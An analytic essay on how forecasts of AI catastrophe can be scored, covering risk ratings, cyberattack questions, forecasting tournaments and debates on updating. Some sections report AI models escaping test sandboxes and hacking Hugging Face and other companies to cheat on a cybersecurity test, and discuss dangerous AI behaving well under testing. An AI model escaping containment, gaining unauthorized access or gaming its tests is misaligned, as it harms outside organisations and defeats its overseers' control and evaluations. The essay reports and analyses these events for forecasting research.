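A question like this resolves according to a company's own classification, which depends on its policy as well as on the model. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that the High rating meant OpenAI believed there was a risk that the agent could meaningfully help novices. Axios reports that OpenAI later began planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. A rating can therefore go up as a precaution, before anyone has shown that a model is that dangerous. A company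 worried about scrutiny might instead rate its models too low. Forecasting these ratings well may depend more on understanding OpenAI than on understanding biology or hacking.

### Cyberattacks that did not happen by the deadline

Actual harm is a better test than a company's rating, and several questions about it have resolved.

| Question | Crowd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion, attributed to an AI cyberattack, before 2025 | 1% | No |
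| Major cyberattack that uses language models in an important way, before 2025 | 0.4% | No |
| Report of an AI independently breaking into another computer system, before 2025 | 5% | No |
| State-linked AI cyberattack that disrupts critical infrastructure in a G20 country, before July 2026 | 4% | No |

The infrastructure question comes from Metaculus, as do *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) and *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024). The question in the last row is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025).

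All four forecasts earned nearly perfect Brier scores, but this is weak evidence of skill. If each event had a 20% chance of happening, all four questions would have resolved No 41% of the time. Some of the forecasts were also easy. The 4% is the crowd's last estimate before the question closed, when almost no time was left for an attack. The question about AI breaking into another system was open for only one day, three weeks before its deadline.

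The rules excluded some serious events. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to do 80 to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets (State of AI, *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*). A similar campaign during the RAND question's period would not have counted, because the rules excluded spying that doesn't disrupt operations. Other conditions are becoming too easy to meet. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) says that attackers' use of AI can now mostly be taken for granted. If so, a question about "AI-enabled" attacks gradually becomes a question about cyberattacks in general. The Forum also argues that the most consequential gap in AI governance is the lack of evidence about actual misuse. Question writers need that evidence to resolve such questions.

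None of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's questions about harm appears to have resolved yet. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens by the end of 2050, is as likely to come before the end of 2035 as after.

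The panel's forecast on cybercrime can be checked much sooner. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The forecast is easy to score because it counts all reported losses, whether or not AI caused them, but for the same reason a correct forecast would provide little evidence about AI's contribution.

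### What British officials reported in November 2026

On 3 November the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months. Officials pointed to the many software flaws companies were finding and fixing with AI, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

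The rise had begun before the agency issued its warning, so the warning did not predict its start. The two statements were also about different things, since an attacker can use AI without exploiting a newly found flaw.

This rise does not contradict the RAND forecast, because the question closed on 1 July, two months before the rise began, and required disruption by a state-linked group. The NCSC described attacks that were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they used familiar weaknesses and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. It was therefore reporting more frequent attacks rather than a new level of severity. In December, the NCSC took a graver view of what AI could do in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

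NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Scoring this forecast would require rules like RAND's about how much AI an attack must use and how much disruption it must cause to count.

Interpreting incident counts takes judgment, because a higher count can mean more searching instead of more harm. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, its records are a fraction of what happens. The database added 108 records between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*. At least one of those incidents dated from 2020. In the next three months, the database's editor searched southeastern European news for incidents that it had missed.

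### AI systems that broke into other companies' computers

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a restricted test environment. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. No customer data was stolen, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the unreleased model had also escaped in other tests without reaching another company's systems.

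Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) had asked about this kind of event fourteen months earlier. The median forecast among 14 forecasters was July 2028, and they gave a one in four chance that it would happen before the end of January 2027. If the Hugging Face incident counts under the question's rules, it happened about two years before the median date.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that experts' assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already shown that models could carry out such an attack. Epoch AI made this argument after the event, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast. The benchmarks also measured whether a model could break into a company, not whether it would do so during a test.

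Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May 2026 during tests by an outside firm, but Google confirmed this only months later. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, according to Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger. A forecasting question about what companies would report by the end of June would not have counted the Gemini incidents, even though they happened in May.

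Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, though with only three cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000. The disclosure is unusual because it includes the number of runs reviewed. Forecasters need that number because a company that runs ten times as many tests should expect ten times as many incidents, even if its models are no more dangerous. But a rate from test environments may not apply to ordinary use.

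None of these incidents comes close to the loss of control described in forecasting questions about catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* relays a distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a "rogue AI" that has left its servers and is evading human control. Cotra's 0.5% forecast for 2026 was for something even more extreme, an unrecoverable loss of control, which she defined on Planned Obsolescence as AI systems that could withstand even a highly coordinated US military effort to destroy or regain control of them. Cotra later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and called it a major warning shot, but the attack did not meet her definition.

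### What to infer from a crossed threshold and a quiet year

Forecasts of AI catastrophe cannot be scored by checking whether AI has crossed a capability threshold or by counting incidents. These methods show whether forecasters were right about AI's abilities and how often AI causes small harms, but not how often a dangerous ability or a small incident leads to mass death.

Several other things must happen before a dangerous AI capability leads to a disaster. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, models this risk with six parameters, including how many people have the resources and intent to attack, how often they succeed, and how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic. AI could make one of these steps much easier, and years could still pass without a disaster.

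Suppose a forecaster gives each of the biosecurity experts' two estimates a 50% chance of being right. A quiet year has a 99.7% chance if the annual risk is 0.3%, and a 98.5% chance if it is 1.5%. After one quiet year, the forecaster should lower the chance that 1.5% is right from 50% to 49.7%. It would take 57 quiet years to make the lower estimate twice as likely as the higher one.

The same calculation shows how many crossed thresholds without a disaster would count as strong evidence. The table assumes that the cases are independent.

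| Claimed chance of disaster after each crossing | Chance of three quiet cases if the claim is right | Quiet cases needed to make the claim implausible (under 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 5 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 |
| 1.5% | 96% | 199 |
| 0.3% | 99% | 998 |

A few threshold crossings without a disaster are good evidence against a forecaster who said that disaster would probably follow each one, but almost no evidence against a forecaster who put the chance at 1%. The cases are also far from independent. OpenAI raised three ratings in 2025, but the periods that followed largely overlap and involve the same models, so the three count as little more than one case.

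People also respond to warnings. The biosecurity experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk, so a year without harm could mean either that the danger was never real or that the safeguards worked. To tell which, a forecaster would need to know whether anyone had tried to misuse the models and what stopped them.

Small incidents give forecasters more data, but forecasters must extrapolate a long way from them to catastrophes. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack causing $100 billion in damage would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a power grid so far. If there are 100 small attacks a year, and attacks become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, one 10,000 times as large should happen about once a century. If they become only six times rarer, it should happen about once in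 13 years. Forecasters can't distinguish these cases by counting small attacks. They could learn more from medium-sized attacks, since those ten times as large as the small ones would happen about 10 times a year in the first case and 17 times in the second.

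## Whether accuracy on AI progress carries over to judgments about catastrophe

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AI catastrophe, so people often judge such forecasts by the forecaster's record on other subjects. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, did this to argue that the risk is low. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3.9%. Philip Tetlock's earlier research had found superforecasters more accurate than experts, so the post concluded that everyone should revise their views. AI has since progressed faster than the superforecasters expected, so the same reasoning now seems to favor the experts' higher estimates.

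### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument for transfer goes like this:

1. Some people forecast AI progress more accurately than others.
2. They do so because they understand AI better.
3. People who understand AI better are also better at judging whether it will cause a catastrophe.
4. Their estimates of that risk therefore deserve more weight.

The evidence that some people forecast AI questions more accurately than others is reasonable but thin. Groups have clearly differed in accuracy, but most individuals have only one scored round, and nobody has shown that the same people are the most accurate year after year.

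Forecasters can also be accurate about AI progress without understanding AI. Extrapolating past trends beat individual participants in the XPT, and anyone can do that without knowing how a language model works. Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated recent progress most and AI experts less, while the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much. A forecaster would have done well by assuming that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. The leaders see unreleased models and decide what to build next, which helps them predict capabilities but doesn't make them better judges of danger. They also have a financial interest in what the public believes about the risk.

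People who understand AI still disagree about the risk of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two prominent researchers, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. In the paper's survey of AI experts, those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations. Judging the risk also requires knowledge of subjects that AI researchers may understand no better than anyone else, such as how governments respond to emergencies.

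### Accuracy and risk estimates in the XPT

The most direct test of transfer compares people's accuracy with their risk estimates, as the Forecasting Research Institute did using the XPT's 38 resolved questions. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of risks by 2100. No position on long-term risk was consistently associated with greater accuracy.

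This result counts against using the XPT's accuracy scores to choose between high and low estimates of risk. It is much weaker evidence that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated, for several reasons.

Many of the questions were about other subjects, and someone can forecast the price of hydrogen well without knowing anything about AI. The four AI results that the institute highlights probably share a cause, so they may provide less evidence than two independent questions would.

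Participants also varied little in skill. Most were superforecasters or specialists, and the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Even if skill matters a great deal across the whole population, its effect could be hard to detect among people who are all fairly skilled.

The tournament was also small for this purpose. With 169 participants, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction. Noisy measurements make a real relationship harder to see, because

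observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy scores × reliability of the risk estimates)

where reliability is the share of the variation that reflects lasting differences between people. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 and the reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.3 × √0.24, or about 0.15, and a study of this size would miss it about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 360 participants.

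Risk estimates may be even less reliable than that. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a related study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower numbers if they first saw the odds of other rare events. Those who have thought about AI risk for years would probably change their answers much less, but even a tenfold change would be as large as the gap between the XPT's superforecasters and its AI experts.

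Finally, two opposite effects may have cancelled out in the overall score. The many questions about unlikely events rewarded people who give low probabilities to dramatic change, while the AI questions rewarded people who expected it. The effects could cancel out if the first group tends to give low estimates of catastrophe and the second group high ones.

### Whether the experts' better AI forecasts favor their risk estimates

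Someone who thinks the risk is high can reply that only the AI questions matter. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters on those questions, and they gave higher estimates of the risk from AI.

This comparison is more relevant than one across all 38 questions, but the two groups differ in many ways. People who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers and so to enter a tournament as experts on it, which means their concern may have come before their expertise. The AI experts' advantage may also come partly from the same optimism about technology that misled the tournament's climate specialists. A better test would compare people within each group, to see whether the experts who were most accurate on AI were more worried than the other experts. But so few AI specialists took part that even this test would reveal little.

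The forecasting group Samotsvety is an exception to both versions of the argument. One reader of the forum post objected that this group, which has an excellent record, had estimated a much higher risk from AI than the XPT's superforecasters. So good generalist forecasters do not all think the risk is low. But Samotsvety had also badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, so a group can underestimate AI's abilities and still be very worried about where they lead.

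### Judging forecasters by how well they predict each other

The XPT's reciprocal scoring offers another way to decide whom to trust, because anyone who predicts other people's forecasts well presumably understands their arguments. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the participants who did this best thought extinction was less likely:

| Group | Chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause: best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
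|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The differences are far larger than any the institute found for ordinary accuracy. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, and this alone could produce the pattern. Suppose the typical answer is 1% and everyone assumes that others agree with them. Someone who believes 1% will predict the others' answers almost perfectly, while someone who believes 20% will be far off. The first person scores better for holding a common opinion, whether or not it is correct. One would need to check whether, among worried people, those who predicted the others well also gave lower estimates than those who did not.

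### Two probabilities in one forecast

Accuracy on capabilities may fail to carry over for a simple reason, which is that a forecast of catastrophe combines two separate judgments:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability by a date) × P(catastrophe given the capability)

Suppose an AI catastrophe can't happen unless AI reaches some dangerous level of ability. One forecaster, Ana, gives a 20% chance that AI will reach that level by 2040, and a 5% chance that reaching it would lead to catastrophe. Another, Ben, gives 80% and 50%. Several years of benchmark results then persuade Ana that Ben was right about the pace of progress.

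| Forecaster | Capability by 2040 | Catastrophe given the capability | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at first | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Ana after learning that progress is fast | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Ben | 80% | 50% | 40% |

Ana was badly wrong about capabilities and has corrected her mistake. Her estimate of the risk has quadrupled but is still a tenth of Ben's, and it would rise only to 5% even if she became certain that the capability would arrive. She and Ben now give the same answers to capability questions, so further benchmark results cannot show which of them is right about the risk.

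Ana's first estimate of the chance of catastrophe was low partly because of an error that feedback exposed, so the record on capabilities was relevant to her estimate. But that record gives no reason to adopt Ben's 50%, since he could have based it on either careful analysis or fiction.

The expert panel's forecasts have a similar structure. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause more than a tenth of humanity to die within five years. The median expert's answers depended on the pace of progress up to 2030:

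| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the experts, without assuming any particular pace of progress, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, both figures would imply that the experts gave rapid progress a chance of about one in four. This estimate is rough, because the panel also considers a middle scenario and medians need not combine this way. An expert with these numbers who became certain of rapid progress would raise their estimate of the risk by 2050 from 2% to 5%. Learning about the pace alone would not bring them to the 25% that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given for the risk from AI.

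The two probabilities can affect each other. The panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. If Ana accepts this, she should raise her 5% as well. Raising it to 10%, for instance, would make her overall estimate 8% instead of 4%. How far she should raise it depends on an argument about adaptation that benchmark scores don't test.

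People can also expect more from AI without expecting more harm. In another of the institute's surveys that spring, the superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by more than the experts had. But 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 42% of the public.

### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

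If Ana and Ben wait until 2040 to compare their forecasts, ordinary scoring can only favor Ana, even if Ben's estimate was better. If humanity survives, Ben's 40% earns a Brier score of 0.16 and Ana's 4% earns 0.0016, where lower is better. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to calculate the scores.

This also destroys the incentive to be honest. The Brier score rewards people for reporting what they believe only if it is applied whatever the outcome. A forecaster who is scored only when humanity survives gets the best score by reporting zero, whatever they believe. The problem is less serious for disasters that leave most people alive, such as the one the expert panel forecast, but decades may pass before anyone can score those forecasts, and one catastrophe, or one century without a catastrophe, would still be a single result.

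### People who agreed about powerful AI and disagreed about catastrophe

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project that comes close to an experiment on the two probabilities. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the results. The project was an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. Eleven participants were specialists concerned about AI risk, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. The other eleven were skeptics, including nine superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, forecasting and arguing, the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours and the concerned group a median of 31.

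According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median concerned participant began with a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and ended with 20%. The median skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they stayed so far apart.

The two groups hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by these figures gives the implied chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists, which is about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. These implied chances differ by a factor of about 170, which accounts for practically all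 of the gap between the groups' final risk estimates.

The calculation depends on which capability one chooses. The groups did disagree about when AI would far exceed humans in every field. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Capability questions could therefore still separate the groups, but only if they are about AI far beyond today's, which no present benchmark measures.

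Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates of the long-run risk. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were both weak cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expects the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

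That seems very little for one of the best questions that 22 people could find in two months. The institute notes that there is probably no single question that would settle the matter for people who disagree this much, because if there were, they would already disagree less. The groups also started from different comparisons. Skeptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The skeptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A benchmark score is hardly any help in deciding which of these starting points is better.

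Most of the project's questions will resolve in 2030, and the results will show which side was more accurate about the years until then. The institute leaves open how much people should then trust that side's forecasts about 2100.

### What the Olympiad forecasts settled

A public disagreement between two AI safety researchers shows how little one resolved question can do to settle a dispute about catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI is very likely to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback, expected a more gradual and manageable transition. In November 2021 they looked for near-term predictions they disagreed on and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

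In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in 2022, Christiano said in advance how he would update on the result. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, because he had given it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, and log₂(16/8) = 1. If it didn't, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. A gold medal would also raise Christiano's probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt leap in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%.

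AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Both forecasts were poor, with Brier scores of 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky. Soon after the post appeared, one trader had bet a Manifold market on the question down from 58% to 40%, and either price would have scored better than both forecasts.

How much the result should change anyone's estimate of catastrophe depends on how much credit carries over from mathematics competitions, and the competition can't determine that. Suppose an observer trusted two researchers equally, one of whom put the risk at 90% and the other at 20%, for an average of 55%. Giving the more worried researcher a full bit of credit would make that researcher's opinion count twice as much as the other's and raise the average to 67%. One reader of Christiano's post thought a ratio of about 1.05 to 1 would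 be more sensible, since neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had spent long on the question. That ratio would raise the average only to 56%. Christiano had at first endorsed doubling Yudkowsky's weight, but later wrote that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

Christiano had also explained why the question revealed so little. It tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, where there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and he and Yudkowsky even favored similar methods for proving theorems. They disagreed more deeply about other things, but couldn't find a clean question on those topics that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky had suggested asking whether, before the world ended, the world economy would double within four years. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but under his terms Yudkowsky would collect only when the end of the world looked too close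 for four more years of growth. Christiano called this unsatisfying.

His promised updates connect the result to both probabilities. If a hard takeoff carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and a gradual one 10%, his figures from before the gold medal would give an average risk of 16% once transformative AI arrives, and a 4% chance of a catastrophe from AI that arrives by 2040 (25% × 16%). After the medal, the risk given arrival would be 20%, and the overall chance 8% (40% × 20%). The overall chance would double, mostly because transformative AI would be more likely to arrive by 2040. But he had also said he would update less if AI won gold in only some years without solving the hardest problems, and the 2025 systems left the hardest problem unsolved.

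The medal may not even have been strong evidence about capabilities. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything a system had solved. If the problems had been slightly different, the same systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would have earned the credit.

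### When better AI makes people more worried

Many people become more worried about AI when they use an impressive new model. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this using the rule that people should not expect their own probability estimates to rise on average. If a forecaster already expects very capable AI, its arrival alone should not shock them.

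In an earlier report, Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI exists, so his estimates implied that he would be 92% sure things would be fine even after seeing machines smarter than people. He realized that he would be much more frightened than that, and concluded that 5% was too low.

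His explanation is that people often feel the danger of a technology only when they see it. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart". They will put the risk of doom at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But the future model seems abstract now, so they may say 10%.

Ana may be making the same mistake. If the capability's arrival would frighten her into raising her estimate of the risk to 50%, and she trusts that reaction, her first estimate should have been at least 20% × 50% = 10%, not 1%. Forecasters can check for this mistake before any new model comes out by writing down the two probabilities separately and imagining that the first has become 100%.

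Carlsmith mostly trusts the later reaction, because his future self will have more information. But he gives the example of someone afraid of flying, who knows that a crash will seem more likely once they board the plane and should not raise their estimate in advance. A forecaster who becomes much more worried after seeing a new model therefore needs to ask what they learned about danger, apart from the model being capable.

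Some increase in worry is rational. Carlsmith describes passengers on a river boat who think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill them. So they put their risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign a mile downstream that says so. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%, even though they will probably survive. Someone who expects powerful AI but thinks it will probably be safe is in the same position and should expect to grow more worried for a while. But without new evidence about the size of the waterfall, the estimate should stop at 10%, and a passenger whose estimate jumps to 50% on seeing no sign has made a mistake, either then or earlier.

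Ajeya Cotra faced this choice in August 2026, when AI was reaching her milestones early and she declined to raise her probabilities for extreme outcomes automatically. She had given a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research during the year and 0.5% to a permanent loss of control. If losing control would require that automation first, the chance of losing control once AI research is automated works out to 5%. Raising the 10% to 15% would then raise the 0.5% to 0.75%, if the 5% stayed the same. The reasons she gave on Planned Obsolescence show that she was cautious even about inferring progress on other kinds of work from progress on easily specified tasks. Task performance is weaker evidence still about the 5%, since AI's ability to plan a birthday party, for example, has little bearing on what happens after AI research is automated.

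### Evidence about the danger of powerful AI

Forecasters need different evidence to learn about the second probability, such as tests of whether AI systems follow instructions, deceive people or resist being shut down. In the adversarial collaboration, concerned participants would learn most from questions about research on aligning AI with human intentions, and skeptics from AI that sought power in harmful ways or from the development of lethal technologies. A result that reassures one group may therefore hardly affect the other.

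Good test results also tend to be weaker evidence than bad ones, because a dangerous AI might behave well during tests. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous, and that a safe system would pass a test 95% of the time and a dangerous one 80% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to 17%, but if it fails, the chance rises to 50%. A test that dangerous systems usually failed would be much more informative, but researchers would need examples of dangerous systems to know how often they fail. Still, if failing a test should increase worry, passing it has to reduce worry at least a little. Carlsmith accepts that things might look fine until shortly before they go badly wrong, but he criticizes a worried acquaintance who would accept experimental evidence for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort.

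Another source is how people respond to danger. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the adversarial collaboration, three said they did so because the release of GPT-4 had led policymakers and the public to start paying attention to AI risk.

Forecasters can practice on questions about such responses. The expert panel's medians give a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not resolve the question, because both models had already been released, but it is evidence about how quickly a government can act. Some panelists thought smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before AI could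 kill a tenth of humanity. A good record on these questions would be more relevant to judgments about catastrophe than a good record on FrontierMath.

Incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 provide evidence about both what AI systems do when nobody intends it and how companies and governments react.

### AI systems as forecasters of catastrophe

The argument for transfer is now being made for language models too. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which several leading language models estimate the chance of catastrophic events and update their forecasts automatically. Part of the case for consulting them is that the best models approach superforecasters' accuracy on ordinary questions. That case infers accuracy about catastrophe from short-run accuracy, an inference the XPT failed to support for people.

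Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how the systems' performance declines on other kinds of questions. He puts conditional questions first, such as how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The chance of catastrophe if AI gains a given capability is also a conditional question.

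Researchers can study this decline more easily in AI systems than in people, because one system can answer thousands of questions under identical circumstances. They could start by measuring how well accuracy on ordinary questions predicts accuracy on conditional questions that resolve within months. A conditional question can be scored only if its condition comes true, so if each condition had a 10% chance, researchers would need about ten questions for every one they could score. They would also have to include questions about rare events, since a system that is well calibrated between 10% and 90% may still be unable to tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 5%.
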